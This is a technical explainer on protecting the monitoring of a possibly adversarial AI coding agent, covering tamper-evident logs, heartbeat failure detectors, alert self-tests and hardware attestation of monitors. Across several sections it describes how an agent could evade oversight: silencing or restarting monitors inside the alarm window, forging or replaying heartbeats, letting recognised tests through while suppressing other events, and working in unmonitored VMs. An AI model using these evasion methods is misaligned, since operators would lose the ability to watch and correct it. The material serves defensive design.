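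An attacker who takes over after entry 4 finds only the key for entry 5. To recover the key for entry 2, the attacker would have to run the hash function backwards, which is infeasible, so they cannot produce a valid tag for an altered entry 2. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The method also encrypts each entry under a key derived from that entry's authentication key, so the attacker cannot read the old entries.

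An attacker can still cut entries off the end of the log. The first three entries keep their valid tags, so the attacker can present them as the whole log. The attacker can't forge a new fourth entry, because its key has been erased. The machine therefore writes a closing entry when a log ends normally, so a missing one is suspicious. But a crash can also end a log abruptly or destroy tags that were still in memory. Ahmad and colleagues point out that tamper-evident systems tend to raise false alarms after ordinary crashes, and that administrators struggle to tell a crash from an attack.

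Cryptography also cannot prevent deletion. Preventing deletion requires a medium that the machine can write to but not erase, and Schneier and Kelsey mention an investigator who attached a printer to a computer for this purpose. They add that their cryptographic method is unnecessary if the machine has a fast and reliable connection to a trusted machine, because it can send every entry there immediately. The virtual machine in the coding-agent example normally has such a connection.

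These techniques protect an entry after it is written, but they do not ensure that it is true. If the agent's program records that all tests passed when it never ran them, the false entry still gets a number, a hash and a valid tag.

Research on secure logging usually assumes that a machine is trustworthy until an intruder takes it over, and tries to protect the entries written before then. That assumption fits an outside intruder better than an AI agent, which might act against its operator from its first command. If it does, the agent's own records have no trustworthy early entries to protect. The kernel's log is reliable until the agent obtains administrator rights, but an agent that starts with those rights can falsify the log from the start. The operator of such an agent needs records from the hypervisor or from a system even further outside the agent's control.

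### The delay between an event and its safe storage

A logger could store each entry somewhere safe before allowing the event to proceed, but this is slow because each message adds a fixed delay. In tests by Ahmad and colleagues, writing data in blocks of 1 MB was up to 78 times as fast as in blocks of 512 bytes. Most loggers therefore collect entries in memory and send them in batches. An attacker who gains administrator rights before the logger sends the next batch can delete the entries that describe the break-in.

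Mishra and Sekar measured this delay for existing Linux loggers in *Sealing the Window*. With auditd and Sysdig, it ranged from 1 to 10 seconds under heavy load. A newer logger, eAudit, was much faster under heavy load but averaged close to 10 seconds on a nearly idle machine, because inactive processor cores held their entries. Mishra and Sekar then timed 15 published exploits that give an ordinary user administrator rights. The three fastest took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds from launch to shutting down the logger.

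HardLog reduces the delay with an audit device, a small separate computer that Ahmad and colleagues connected to the monitored machine by USB. The device stores new entries and does not change or delete old ones unless the administrator sends an authenticated command. Before the machine starts a program, changes a permission or takes one of a few similar actions, the kernel waits for the device to confirm that it has received all entries so far. Attackers usually need one of these actions to take control. More frequent events, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately, and their entries follow shortly afterwards.

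The maximum delay for these frequent events is 2t + c, where t is the time to send a full buffer and c is a small allowance for interrupting other work. The transfer time is doubled because an entry that just misses one transfer has to wait for it to finish before its own starts. Sending a full 1 MB buffer took about 6 milliseconds, so the maximum delay is about 12 milliseconds plus c. In a stress test with 12 threads producing entries as fast as possible, the longest delay was just under 15 milliseconds with the 1 MB buffer and 83 milliseconds with a 10 MB buffer.

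Across eight common applications, HardLog caused an average slowdown of 6.3%, compared with 9.5% for auditd, which has no special protection against tampering. But it slowed Redis, a database that makes very many small requests, by 48%. The prototype's parts cost $120. The device has no network connection of its own, so an administrator must retrieve the log through the monitored machine, and an attacker who controls that machine can block retrieval until somebody recovers the machine. Microsoft archived the prototype's published code in August 2025.

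Fifteen milliseconds may not be short enough. Ahmad and colleagues argued that attacks can easily take hundreds of milliseconds, so most of the evidence would be safe before the attacker could reach it. The exploit times that Mishra and Sekar measured contradict this, at least for a well-prepared attacker. All three of HardLog's inventors later worked on *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), which found that a simple attack needed only about 5 milliseconds to load code into the kernel and overwrite a chosen part of memory. HardLog would still preserve everything up to the last program launch or permission change before the takeover.

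Newer designs are faster. Before each event proceeds, OmniLog, built by Gandhi and colleagues, copies the event's entry into memory that the operating system cannot access. It writes the entry to disk later. OmniLog slowed applications by 3.2% on an Arm computer and 3.6% on an x86 one, but it requires a trusted layer beneath the operating system. WinSeal, from Mishra and Sekar, needs no special hardware and sends its entries to a remote server that only accepts additions. Its typical delay was 0.7 to 5 milliseconds, with peaks below 10, and it slowed demanding workloads by 9.5%.

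WinSeal's peak delay may exceed the 8 milliseconds that the fastest exploit takes, and a network interruption makes the delay much longer. Mishra and Sekar therefore also offer authentication codes, which raise the slowdown to 15%. Each code's key depends on the entry's number, so later entries can still be checked after one is lost, which was not possible in earlier systems.

Fast storage is of little use if the logger never records the attack. For each of 164 published kernel exploits, Gandhi and colleagues counted how many of its system calls (requests to the kernel) would be recorded under seven sets of logging rules. The best set, which HardLog also used, recorded an average of 15.4% of an exploit's calls, and five of the seven recorded nothing for more than 40% of the exploits. An investigator may be able to reconstruct an attack from a few well-chosen entries, so 15.4% may be enough,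 but if the logger records nothing, there is no evidence to protect. OmniLog addresses this by recording every system call.

The delay matters less for a coding agent's tool calls. A language model often takes seconds to generate its next command, so the software that runs its commands can wait a few milliseconds for the collector to confirm each entry with little slowdown. But a script that the agent has written runs at the machine's full speed, so the delay matters as much there as it does with any other attacker.

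### Inferring an agent's work from radio emissions

Gandhi and colleagues call log entries written after a machine is taken over "worthless". ClawGuard, by Gan and colleagues, looks for evidence in the machine's radio emissions instead. The currents in a computer's processor and memory change with the work it is doing, and its wiring acts as a weak antenna, so its emissions change too. An agent's skills, such as querying a database or compressing log files, last for seconds, and each uses the processor, memory and disk in a different pattern, which ClawGuard tries to recognise from the emissions.

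The researchers placed two radio receivers about 2 cm from a laptop, with no electrical or software connection to it. They made 12,232 recordings of 16 harmless skills and 22 attack skills. A classifier examined short stretches of each recording, typically half a second long, and combined the results into one verdict. This was meant to catch brief attacks hidden in longer tasks. The equipment costs around $1,500.

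On a test set of 10,150 normal recordings and 1,650 attacks, ClawGuard detected every attack and raised a false alarm on 1.16% of the normal recordings, or about 118. That rate would still be a burden in practice, because if one task in 10,000 were an attack, there would be about 116 false alarms for each attack.

This result is probably too optimistic. In another test at the same radio frequencies, ClawGuard caught only 83% to 86% of the attacks. Gan and colleagues also found that one of those frequencies partly reflected how the operating system adjusts the processor's speed, which an attacker with administrator rights can change. They used measurements to choose two better frequencies and made new recordings. ClawGuard then caught 90.3% of the attacks but raised false alarms on 30% of the background recordings. The new recordings contained attacks and idle time but none of the 16 harmless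 skills, so they do not show how often ordinary work would trigger an alarm.

ClawGuard is also poor at identifying which skill is running. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 with three skills but only 0.15 with 16. The signals contained about 18 times as much information about the recording session as about the skill, since things like temperature differ between sessions. This is a serious obstacle to the larger goal of reconstructing the agent's whole workflow and comparing it with an approved plan stored out of the agent's reach. Gan and colleagues have not yet tested that comparison on a large set of attacks.

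ClawGuard's threat model excludes attackers who alter the hardware, gain access to the receivers or jam them with a transmitter. The paper also acknowledges that ClawGuard may miss an attack whose emissions imitate those of a harmless skill, and that an attacker could try working in bursts of less than half a second. The main results come from a single laptop, and the system would need recalibration for a different device or even a different day. It also has to be trained on examples of attacks, because detectors trained only on normal activity did little better than chance.

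The operator of a coding agent in a cloud data centre usually can't put a receiver next to the server, which may also be running other customers' programs. Even with a good signal, sending a file to the wrong recipient would produce much the same emissions as sending it to the right one. The log of the service that received the file would show the recipient.

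## Heartbeats that reveal a silenced monitor

Protected records are of little use if the monitor that should read them has stopped. The monitor sends a heartbeat whether or not it has anything to report, which helps the collector tell a stopped monitor from an idle agent.

### From watchdog timers to network heartbeats

The hardware version of this idea is the watchdog timer, a circuit that counts down to zero. A working program restarts the count at regular intervals, typically between ten milliseconds and a minute. If the program hangs, the count reaches zero, and the circuit restarts the computer or switches off the motors and heaters it controls. Space probes need watchdog timers because nobody can reach a probe to restart it by hand.

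A basic timer misses a program stuck in a loop that includes the instruction to restart the count. A windowed watchdog catches many such loops by accepting a restart only within a set interval, such as 80 to 100 milliseconds after the previous one. A short loop usually restarts the count too early, which the watchdog treats as a fault.

The timer's usefulness still depends on what the program, often a small background process on Linux, checks before it restarts the count. If it checks nothing, the timer never runs out while that program is working, even if everything else on the machine has failed. An attacker with administrator rights is a bigger problem because they can usually restart the count themselves, and can often lengthen the interval or turn the timer off.

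A network heartbeat moves the timer to another machine. In the coding-agent example, the monitor might send the collector a numbered message every 10 seconds. If a message doesn't arrive within half a second, the collector counts a miss, and if one does, it resets the count to zero. After three consecutive misses, it raises an alarm, which may page a person or halt the agent.

### A silent monitor or a slow one

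The collector can never be certain that a silent monitor has stopped. If no heartbeat has arrived for 30 seconds, the agent may have killed the monitor, or the network may have delayed a heartbeat. The collector has received the same messages in both cases, so any fixed rule leads it to the same conclusion, which is wrong in one of them. Extending the wait to a minute leaves the same ambiguity if a heartbeat can take 61 seconds to arrive.

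In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg studied this problem for networks with no upper limit on message delay. They define a failure detector as a mechanism that lists the processes it suspects have crashed. Completeness requires it to suspect every crashed process eventually, and accuracy limits how often it may suspect a working one. A detector can easily achieve either property alone, by suspecting every process for completeness or none for accuracy.

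Earlier research had shown that in such a network, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of machines reaches a common decision if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg traced this to the difficulty of telling a crashed process from a very slow one. They then showed that if most of the machines keep working, they can reach a decision even with a detector that makes infinitely many mistakes, as long as it eventually suspects every crashed machine and eventually stops suspecting at least one working machine. If the detector doesn't meet these conditions, machines following their procedures may never reach a decision, but they never reach contradictory ones. Operators can aim for something similar by making sure that a false alarm causes only a delay.

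Chandra and Toueg also outline a detector that adapts to slow networks. Whenever a heartbeat arrives after the receiver has timed out waiting for it, the receiver lengthens the timeout for that sender. This is sensible when only the network causes delays. But an attacker who can delay messages could keep lengthening the timeout, and so silence the monitor for longer and longer without being detected. A security system therefore needs a firm upper limit on the timeout.

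### The price of a fast alarm

The number of consecutive misses that triggers an alarm, k, determines both how quickly the collector detects a dead monitor and how often it raises a false alarm about a working one. Let p be the probability that the network loses a heartbeat and N the number of heartbeats per year. A false alarm occurs when one heartbeat arrives and the next k are all lost. If losses are independent, the expected number of false alarms per year is N(1 − p)pᵏ.

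A monitor that sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds sends 3,153,600 a year. With a 1% loss rate and an alarm after three misses, the formula gives 3,153,600 × 0.99 × 0.01³, or about three false alarms per monitor per year. When a monitor really fails, the third miss comes about 20 seconds later if a heartbeat was just about to be sent, or about 30 seconds later if one had just been sent.

| Consecutive misses before an alarm | Longest delay | False alarms per monitor per year | False alarms per year from 1,000 monitors |
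|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 seconds | 312 | 312,000 |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 4 | 40 seconds | 0.03 | 31 |
| 5 | 50 seconds | 0.0003 | 0.3 |

Three false alarms a year is tolerable for one monitor, but at that rate 1,000 monitors would produce eight or nine a day. If an attacker silenced one monitor a month, only about one alarm in 260 would be genuine, and the staff would probably stop investigating. With a limit of five misses, nearly every alarm would be genuine, and the collector would wait only 20 seconds longer.

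In *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000) worked out a systematic way to choose these settings. They measure how long a detector takes to notice a crash, how much time passes between its mistakes, and how long each mistake lasts. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between two detectors in one of their examples, which are each right 75% of the time although one makes four times as many mistakes. An engineer who gets a phone call for every alarm would prefer the detector with fewer mistakes. If the alarm halts a coding agent until the next heartbeat arrives, the total duration of the mistakes matters more.

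Chen and colleagues also found a weakness in the usual design, which starts a new countdown whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the last heartbeat before a crash arrives late, the countdown starts late, so the worst-case detection time includes the longest possible network delay. Their algorithm instead sets each heartbeat's deadline δ seconds after its scheduled sending time. The collector raises an alarm if it has not received that heartbeat or a later one by then. If the monitor sends a heartbeat every η seconds, the collector therefore detects a crash within η + δ seconds, however the network behaves.

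One of their examples is close to the coding-agent case. The detector must notice a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of messages and delays the others by an average of 0.02 seconds. The method gives a period of 9.97 seconds and a deadline of 20.03 seconds.

These odd-looking numbers leave just enough time for a third heartbeat. It leaves 19.94 seconds after the first is due, so it has 0.09 seconds to arrive before the deadline. With a period of exactly 10 seconds and a deadline of 20, the third heartbeat would leave at the deadline and always arrive too late. Two losses in a row would then cause a false alarm, which would happen about every 28 hours according to their formula.

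### When heartbeats fail together

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the network loses each heartbeat independently. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption and note that it holds only if the heartbeats are far enough apart. Real networks often lose several messages in a row, for example when a link is overloaded. *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* (2003) examines such networks.

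Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats overall, but after losing one it has a 50% chance of losing the next. An alarm after three misses then produces about 3,900 false alarms per monitor per year, and an alarm after five produces about 990. Going from three misses to five therefore makes false alarms only four times rarer, compared with 10,000 times rarer when losses are independent.

Sending heartbeats more often has the same problem. With a 5-second period and an alarm after six misses, the longest delay is still 30 seconds, and the formula gives one false alarm per monitor in about 160,000 years. That estimate isn't credible, because a single interruption can easily block six heartbeats sent within 30 seconds.

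Failures that affect many monitors at once are even more disruptive. If 1,000 monitors share a network switch that fails for one minute each month, every monitor misses six heartbeats during each failure. With a limit of five misses, the collector then raises about 12,000 false alarms a year, compared with the 0.3 predicted in the table. A limit of seven misses would avoid these alarms but increase the longest delay to 70 seconds.

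The collector can instead group alarms that start at about the same time and send the operator a single message. Their common cause may still be an attack, such as a malicious update to the monitoring software. An attacker could also use a real outage as cover for silencing one monitor, so when the outage ends, the collector should check which monitors have not returned and which have restarted.

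Other records can help explain a silence. If the network gateway shows the agent's virtual machine still sending data while its monitor is silent, a general network failure is unlikely. This comparison is particularly useful for laptops, which go silent whenever their owners close the lid. A laptop that is still uploading files while its security software is silent deserves immediate attention.

Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the loss rate and delays from recent heartbeats, because a corporate network behaves differently at night than during working hours. The heartbeats' sequence numbers show how many are missing. Before choosing a limit based on the independent-loss formula, an operator should also use old records to count how often several monitors fell silent together.

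### Heartbeats that an attacker cannot forge

Failure-detector theory of this kind deals with crashes, and a crashed monitor sends nothing. But an agent that kills its monitor could send heartbeats in the monitor's place. A secure heartbeat therefore needs a digital signature or an authentication code.

The signing key must be outside the monitored system. If the monitor runs as a process in the agent's virtual machine, an agent with administrator rights can read the key from the monitor's memory. If the key is in a security chip that signs anything the virtual machine submits, the agent can still submit its own heartbeats for signing. Putting both the monitor and the key on the host is safer. A heartbeat can also carry a hardware attestation, which adds evidence about the software that produced the heartbeat.

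A valid signature doesn't show that a heartbeat is new, since an attacker could record an old one and send it again. If each heartbeat contains a counter, the collector can reject any number it has already received. But an attacker who gains access to the signing key for a few minutes can sign the next week's heartbeats in advance.

A fresh challenge prevents this. The collector sends the monitor an unpredictable number, which the monitor has to sign and return within a few seconds, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. This requires a channel to the monitor as well as from it, which gives attackers another interface to probe. It also means that either the challenge or the reply can be lost. If the network loses 1% of messages in each direction, an alarm after three misses produces about 24 false alarms a year instead of three.

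An attacker who controls the channel may also hold back genuine heartbeats and release them after silencing the monitor. In the usual design, where every arrival starts a new countdown, an attacker could save enough heartbeats to cover hours of silence. The deadlines that Chen and colleagues introduced to detect crashes also limit this attack, because a saved heartbeat becomes useless once its deadline and the next one have passed. With their example settings, saved heartbeats would cover at most 30 seconds. This defence requires the collector and the monitor to have synchronised clocks that the attacker cannot change.

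Short silences are a problem even when nobody can forge or delay heartbeats. If the collector allows two misses, an agent that can stop and restart the monitor can silence it for nearly 30 seconds without raising an alarm, far longer than the fastest exploits that Mishra and Sekar timed, which took about 10 milliseconds. Each heartbeat should include the monitor's start time and the number of its latest log entry, and the collector should record every miss, even those that don't raise an alarm. A restart then leaves evidence, but the collector finds it only afterwards.

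The heartbeats should also travel out-of-band. If an agent blocks in-band heartbeats, the resulting alarm looks like an ordinary network fault, and an operator who sees such alarms often may start to ignore them. A separate link from the host avoids this. Sending each heartbeat over two independent links also reduces false alarms. If each link loses 1% of messages, both copies of a heartbeat are lost only 0.01% of the time. An alarm after two misses would then produce about 0.03 false alarms a year, with a longest delay of 20 seconds.

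The collector also needs a list of the monitors that should exist. If it builds this list from the heartbeats it receives, it cannot detect that a monitor never started. An agent that can create virtual machines could then create one without a monitor and work there. The list should come from the service that creates the machines, and the agent must not be able to edit the list or mark a monitor as retired.

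*Heimdall* (Chandrasekar and Actis, 2026), a paper from the security company Straiker, describes the company's system for testing high-risk AI agents, which combines many of these measures. A collector outside the agent's virtual machine has a list of expected sources and heartbeat intervals, and each record identifies its source and includes sequence data that reveals gaps. The computer that runs the agent cannot certify that its own controls are healthy. If a required heartbeat disappears or the collector stops acknowledging messages, the system stops the test and pages a person. The paper is a vendor's account of its own product and gives no figures for false alarms or missed failures.

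### A monitor can be alive without working

A heartbeat shows only that something capable of sending it is still running. The part of the monitor that reads tool calls may have crashed while another part keeps sending heartbeats, or somebody may have emptied the monitor's rules file. These failures can last for months because a working monitor also reports nothing when there is nothing to detect.

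Some alerting rules check for the wrong condition and therefore never raise an alarm. *Never-firing alerts*, a blog post from the monitoring software company VictoriaMetrics, discusses such rules. Neither heartbeats nor protected logs reveal the mistake, because the rest of the monitoring system can be working correctly.

Operators of Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, test part of this path with an alert that is always active. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* explains that the alert should continually reach a receiver, and that an outside service should raise the alarm when it stops. The service must be outside because a broken alerting system cannot report its own failure. This test can reveal wrong passwords, blocked connections and incorrect settings in the component that sends alerts.

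PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* reproduces the rule behind this alert, a constant that is always true. The rule needs no data from the monitored machines, so the alert stays active even if every sensor has failed. The alert therefore tests the path from the rules to the receiver, but not the path from the sensors to the rules.

Settings can also make the test useless. *Always Firing Alerts*, a page in the database company Yellowbrick's documentation, describes a configuration that sends the alert to a null receiver to avoid unnecessary noise. The alert then generates no notifications, so nobody will notice when it stops unless the operator adds another check.

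A better test starts with an event that the monitor should detect. The Tor Project's *prometheus self-monitoring*, a planning note from the organisation behind the Tor anonymity network, covers the case in which the monitoring server is running with an empty configuration. It mentions a test that submits a measurement from outside and checks whether an alert goes out. A server with no rules would still send heartbeats but would fail this test.

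In the coding-agent example, a test program could try to read a decoy private key inside the virtual machine. The monitor has to record the attempt and match it to a rule, and the alarm has to reach the collector and then the service that notifies people. The operator gives the collector the time and details of each test in advance. If the expected alarm doesn't arrive within a minute, the collector raises a different alarm.

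An agent that can recognise the tests could let them through and suppress everything else, so the operator should run them at unpredictable times and make them look like real attacks, with no label in the event. Only the collector needs a record of which events are tests. It must compare each event's details exactly with that record, so that a real theft at about the same time isn't mistaken for part of the test.

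Each test also exercises only some of the rules. If a monitor has 200 rules and the operator tests a different one every hour, a full cycle takes more than eight days. A rule the agent disabled would go unnoticed for about four days on average. It makes sense to test the most important rules more often, particularly those that protect credentials and production databases.

Monitors that use a language model are harder to test because they miss some attacks even when they work properly. If a healthy monitor detects 95% of test events, a single miss is weak evidence that it has been silenced, but the chance of three misses in a row is only about 0.01%. With hourly tests and an alarm after three consecutive misses, the formula for heartbeats predicts about one false alarm a year. This rule can delay detection by up to three hours. The estimate also assumes that misses are independent, which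 may not be true if the monitor has trouble with one particular kind of test.

### How often attackers silence monitors

The most useful figures on disabled security software come from attacks using ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Cisco Talos' *2024 Year in Review* (2025) reports that attackers removed security software in 48% of the ransomware cases the company's incident responders handled, and tried but failed in 4%. They made no attempt in 31%, and the responders could not determine what happened in the remaining 17%.

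The 48% is a share of all cases. Among attempts with a known outcome, about 92% succeeded. In its full report, Cisco Talos (2025) writes that attackers tried to disable poorly configured products in most cases and succeeded "nearly 50% of the time", which could easily be misread as a success rate per attempt. The success rate across all organisations may be below 92%, because those whose security software survived the attack had less reason to call for help.

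Cisco Talos also found many cases in which attackers did not need to disable anything because the security product was in audit-only mode, alerting an administrator to malicious activity but not blocking it. Heartbeats from such a product would have looked normal throughout the attack. A test with a harmless event would have revealed the problem if it checked that the product blocked the event as well as raising an alarm.

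There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* gives no new figure for disabled security software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026) reports a warning from the security company Halcyon that leading ransomware groups now routinely shut down endpoint detection and response, the software that monitors individual computers, before they start encrypting. Halcyon's claim fits the Talos data, but it describes the groups' usual methods, not how often they succeed.

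Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on a larger set of 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, but doesn't count disabled security tools either. Its investigators found unprotected systems in 29.35% of cases. A collector that built its list of monitors from incoming heartbeats would have had no record of such systems. Missing logs were even more common, most often because the logs were unavailable rather than because of sabotage. Problems with short storage periods had doubled since the previous year. Some firewalls kept logs for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours.

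None of these publications reports how often a lost heartbeat led someone to detect an attack, and there seems to be no good measurement elsewhere. Incident data is badly suited to the question, because a company that notices a silent monitor and stops the attacker within minutes may never call in outside investigators. A proper study would have to record when each monitor fell silent, when the alarm went out and whether anyone acted on it. It would also have to count the silences that turned out to be harmless.

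The timing of ransomware attacks suggests that heartbeats could help a great deal. Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) puts the average time from break-in to ransom at 20 hours in 2025. In the Sophos cases, attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the Windows service that manages a company's accounts. Talos found that attackers tend to disable security software early. An alarm after 50 seconds would often leave hours to respond, and waiting for five misses instead of three would use up little of that time. But somebody has to be available outside business hours, when Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware.

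A coding agent can delete a database in seconds, so even an alarm that sounds after 20 seconds would be too late to prevent it. An operator can at least measure the delay by stopping a monitor on purpose and timing the alarm and the response. Straiker's acceptance tests do part of this. They interrupt required sensors and omit or reorder records, then check that the tampering is visible and that the system stops the agent automatically.

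## How hardware attestation shows what code a monitor runs

Heartbeats and test events can miss an attacker who replaces a monitor's program with a weaker one. Hardware attestation provides more direct evidence by producing a signed statement of which software the machine loaded. The hardware holds the signing key, so an attacker who takes over the machine's software shouldn't be able to forge a statement.

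Suppose the monitor in the coding-agent example now runs on its own small server, and the agent's host sends it the tool calls and file records.

### One attestation from start to finish

The usual names for the participants come from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. The attester is the machine that provides evidence about itself, in this case the monitor's server. The verifier compares that evidence with expected values, and in the example it is a small service in the collector's cloud account. The relying party is the collector, which uses the verifier's result to accept or reject the monitor's heartbeats.

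The server builds up the evidence as it starts. Code in read-only memory (ROM) computes a hash of the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) and then starts it. The bootloader hashes the kernel before starting it, and the kernel does the same with the monitor. Engineers call these hashes measurements and the procedure measured boot.

The measurements go to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip whose registers software cannot overwrite. Software can only submit a measurement, which the chip combines with the register's current value:

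new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || means that the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The table shows one register's values during a normal start and a start with an altered kernel, again using short invented hashes.

| Component | Its measurement | Register after a normal start | Register if the kernel is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting value) | – | 0000 | 0000 |
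| Bootloader | 3b7e | 91c4 | 91c4 |
| Kernel | a05d (altered: 6f12) | 2de8 | c773 |
| Monitor | 48f9 | f016 | 5ba2 |

The bootloader measures the altered kernel before starting it, so the register already contains c773 when the attacker's code first runs. That code can load a weakened monitor and submit the genuine monitor's measurement, 48f9, but the register would then contain 5ba2 instead of the expected f016. To reach f016, the attacker would need a measurement that turns c773 into f016, and finding one is practically impossible. Changing the bootloader or the monitor, or loading the same components in a different order, would also change the final value.

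The TPM's measurement registers work like the hash chain in a tamper-evident log. An attacker who controls the logging machine can recalculate the log's chain from the beginning, but can't do the same to the registers because the TPM resets them only when the machine restarts, and the ROM then measures everything again.

Nothing measures the ROM itself, so it is part of the root of trust, along with the TPM. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM depends on other components to supply all its measurements. Flawed code in the ROM could therefore supply false measurements.

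Measured boot also doesn't stop altered software from running. For that, a server can add Secure Boot, which refuses to start code without a valid signature.

### The signed quote

The collector needs the register's value in a form that the server cannot forge. As with a heartbeat challenge, the verifier sends the server an unpredictable number. The TPM signs that number together with the register values, producing what is called a quote. An altered kernel can block the request, but it cannot sign a false value because the signing key never leaves the chip.

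When the quote arrives, the verifier checks its signature. To confirm that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, the verifier follows a chain of certificates from the key to the manufacturer's root certificate, a copy of which it already holds. It then checks that the quote contains the number it just sent, which rules out a replay. If the register value is also on its list of expected values, the verifier reports success to the collector. Until then, the collector treats the monitor as untrusted.

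A compromised server could still forward the challenge to a healthy server and return that server's quote. The verifier therefore has to know which chip belongs to which monitor. Birkholz and colleagues similarly warn that on a company network, a certificate identifying a laptop's manufacturer doesn't show that the company owns the laptop.

*RFC 9334* describes two alternatives to the unpredictable number. A machine with a trustworthy clock can sign the time. Or a separate service can regularly send a new identifier to all participants, so the verifier doesn't have to store a different number for each monitor. All three methods show when the machine signed the quote, but not when it took the measurements. If the monitor's server started 90 days ago, a quote it signed one second ago can contain software measurements that are 90 days old.

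The architecture also allows the verifier to give its result to the attester, which then presents it to relying parties, much as a traveller shows a passport. This reduces the verifier's workload, but a compromised monitor could keep presenting a result it received before the compromise. It is safer for the collector to forward each new quote to the verifier, an arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues compare to an employer's background check.

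### Confidential virtual machines

In a cloud data centre, the monitor usually runs in a virtual machine on shared hardware. Anyone who controls the host can change the monitor's memory after startup. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor-protected area designed to prevent this. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, by encrypting its memory with a key the hypervisor doesn't have. If the agent escaped its own virtual machine and took over the host, it could stop a monitor protected this way but should not be able to read or alter it.

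If the operator made the agent's virtual machine confidential, the hypervisor could no longer read its memory, and a monitor based on virtual machine introspection would stop working. Protecting the monitor's virtual machine instead avoids this problem, although the monitor still depends on the host for its telemetry.

On Intel processors, a component called the TDX module keeps the measurements. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, explains that one fixed value covers the virtual machine's firmware and initial configuration. Four more registers, which work like those of a TPM, typically record firmware data, the kernel, the boot settings and events after startup, such as the launch of a monitor. The TDX module puts all these values in a report. A small protected program called the quoting enclave then checks the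 report and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel.

The monitor can add 64 bytes of its own data to the report, enough for a 32-byte challenge and a 32-byte hash of a public key for encrypting secrets sent to the monitor. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the quote also has a field for a hash of the owner's configuration. An operator could use this field for the monitor's settings, as long as the monitor checks its actual settings against the hash when it starts.

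In AMD's version, a separate security processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory. Eisoldt and colleagues warn that this measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, so a machine with an altered kernel can produce the same value as the original. The remedy is to store hashes of the kernel, its startup settings and its initial file system in a table inside the firmware. The firmware then checks each component against the table. An altered kernel fails this check unless the attacker also changes the table, which changes the measurement. The measurement also covers the monitor if the operator puts it in the initial file system.

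Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major cloud providers control critical parts of the trusted software in these designs, and that some intervene in the attestation process. This contradicts the main promise of confidential computing, that customers don't have to trust their provider. It is a smaller problem for the operator of a coding agent, who mainly wants protection from the agent, but somebody who took over the provider's administrative systems might be able to defeat the attestation as well.

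### Monitors that run on GPUs

A monitor based on a language model usually needs a GPU, which has its own memory and firmware, and a CPU's attestation covers neither. Nvidia has offered attestation for GPUs since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia has published few details about how this attestation works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

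Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique secret fused into the chip. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. A checking program inside the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy so that a compromised driver can't substitute a different chain. It also uses an Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the five.

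The program then requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records for components such as firmware and configuration. It looks up the driver and firmware versions and downloads the matching lists of expected values from another Nvidia service. After verifying the signatures on those lists, it compares the measurements with the expected values. The operator should allow the GPU to accept work only if everything matches. These steps run inside the confidential virtual machine, so a remote verifier has to check that machine first.

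The amount of protection depends on the GPU's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the NVLink connections between GPUs, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

| Part of the monitor's workload | TDX or SEV-SNP alone | With an H100 | With a Blackwell GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, prompts and verdicts in main memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
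| Data travelling between CPU and GPU | Not covered | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Model weights and calculations in GPU memory | Not covered | The host has no access, but the data is unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Data travelling over NVLink between GPUs | Not covered | Unencrypted | Encrypted |

Confidential computing can run with little loss of throughput. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran language models with and without it on one server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs. It reduced throughput by 1% to 3% when the system was well configured and by 30% to 40% when it was poorly configured. They work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in the result. They also assumed the system was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes.

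A monitor may lose more performance than the average application. Asad and Grunseid list workloads with long inputs and short outputs among those with high losses, and a monitor that reads a long transcript and returns a one-word verdict fits that description. Most of the extra loss with long inputs comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, so a monitor small enough to run on a single GPU should largely avoid it.

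The GPU's measurements cover its firmware and configuration, not the model. The weights are loaded later as data, so software in the confidential virtual machine has to hash them and add the result to a register. Otherwise, an attacker could swap in a model trained to overlook certain attacks, and the attestation would still succeed. If the monitor sends its questions to a model hosted by another company, an attestation of the operator's own server does not cover that model.

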